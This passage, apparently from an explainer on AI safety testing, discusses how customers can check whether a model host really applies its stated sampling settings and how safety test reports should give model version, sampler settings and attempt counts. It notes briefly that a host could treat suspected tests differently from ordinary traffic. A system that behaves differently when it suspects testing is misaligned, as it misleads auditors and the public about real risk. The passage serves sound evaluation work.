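| 0.1% | 2,995 |

One such token is strong evidence against the host, unless the token was so close to the threshold that rounding could have let it in. But the last row is a problem for safety. In the four-token example, a host that claims to use top-k with $k = 3$ but actually uses plain sampling differs only when it produces D. The customer would have to draw about 3,000 responses to this prompt to have a good chance of catching the host, and would do so only by receiving the forbidden answer. Longer responses help because each token is another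 chance to detect the difference.

These checks cover only the requests that someone examines, and a host could treat suspected tests differently from other traffic. Customers of closed models can't run the checks at all because they don't have the weights, so they have to rely on the provider or on an outside auditor with access.

### Reporting the settings and the number of attempts

A published test result is hard to interpret without knowing which sampler produced it. Suppose a tester reports that a model gave no harmful answers at temperature 0. If the tester used a service that ignores the temperature setting, the result describes the service's default sampler. Even if the setting worked, the result may be weak evidence about a product that runs the model at a higher temperature.

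A useful report would give the exact model version, the date, the reasoning effort and the service that handled the requests. If the sampler settings are adjustable, it would also give their values and the order in which the software applies them. The date matters because a provider can change what runs behind the same model name, as Google did with Gemini 3.5 Flash.

The number of attempts is just as important. "The model failed on 5 percent of prompts" could mean that 5 percent of single responses failed, or that 5 percent of prompts failed at least once in 100 tries. If every prompt were equally risky, the second would imply a failure probability of about 0.05 percent per response. A report that gives the number of responses and failures for each prompt lets readers calculate either figure and see whether a few prompts account for most of the risk.
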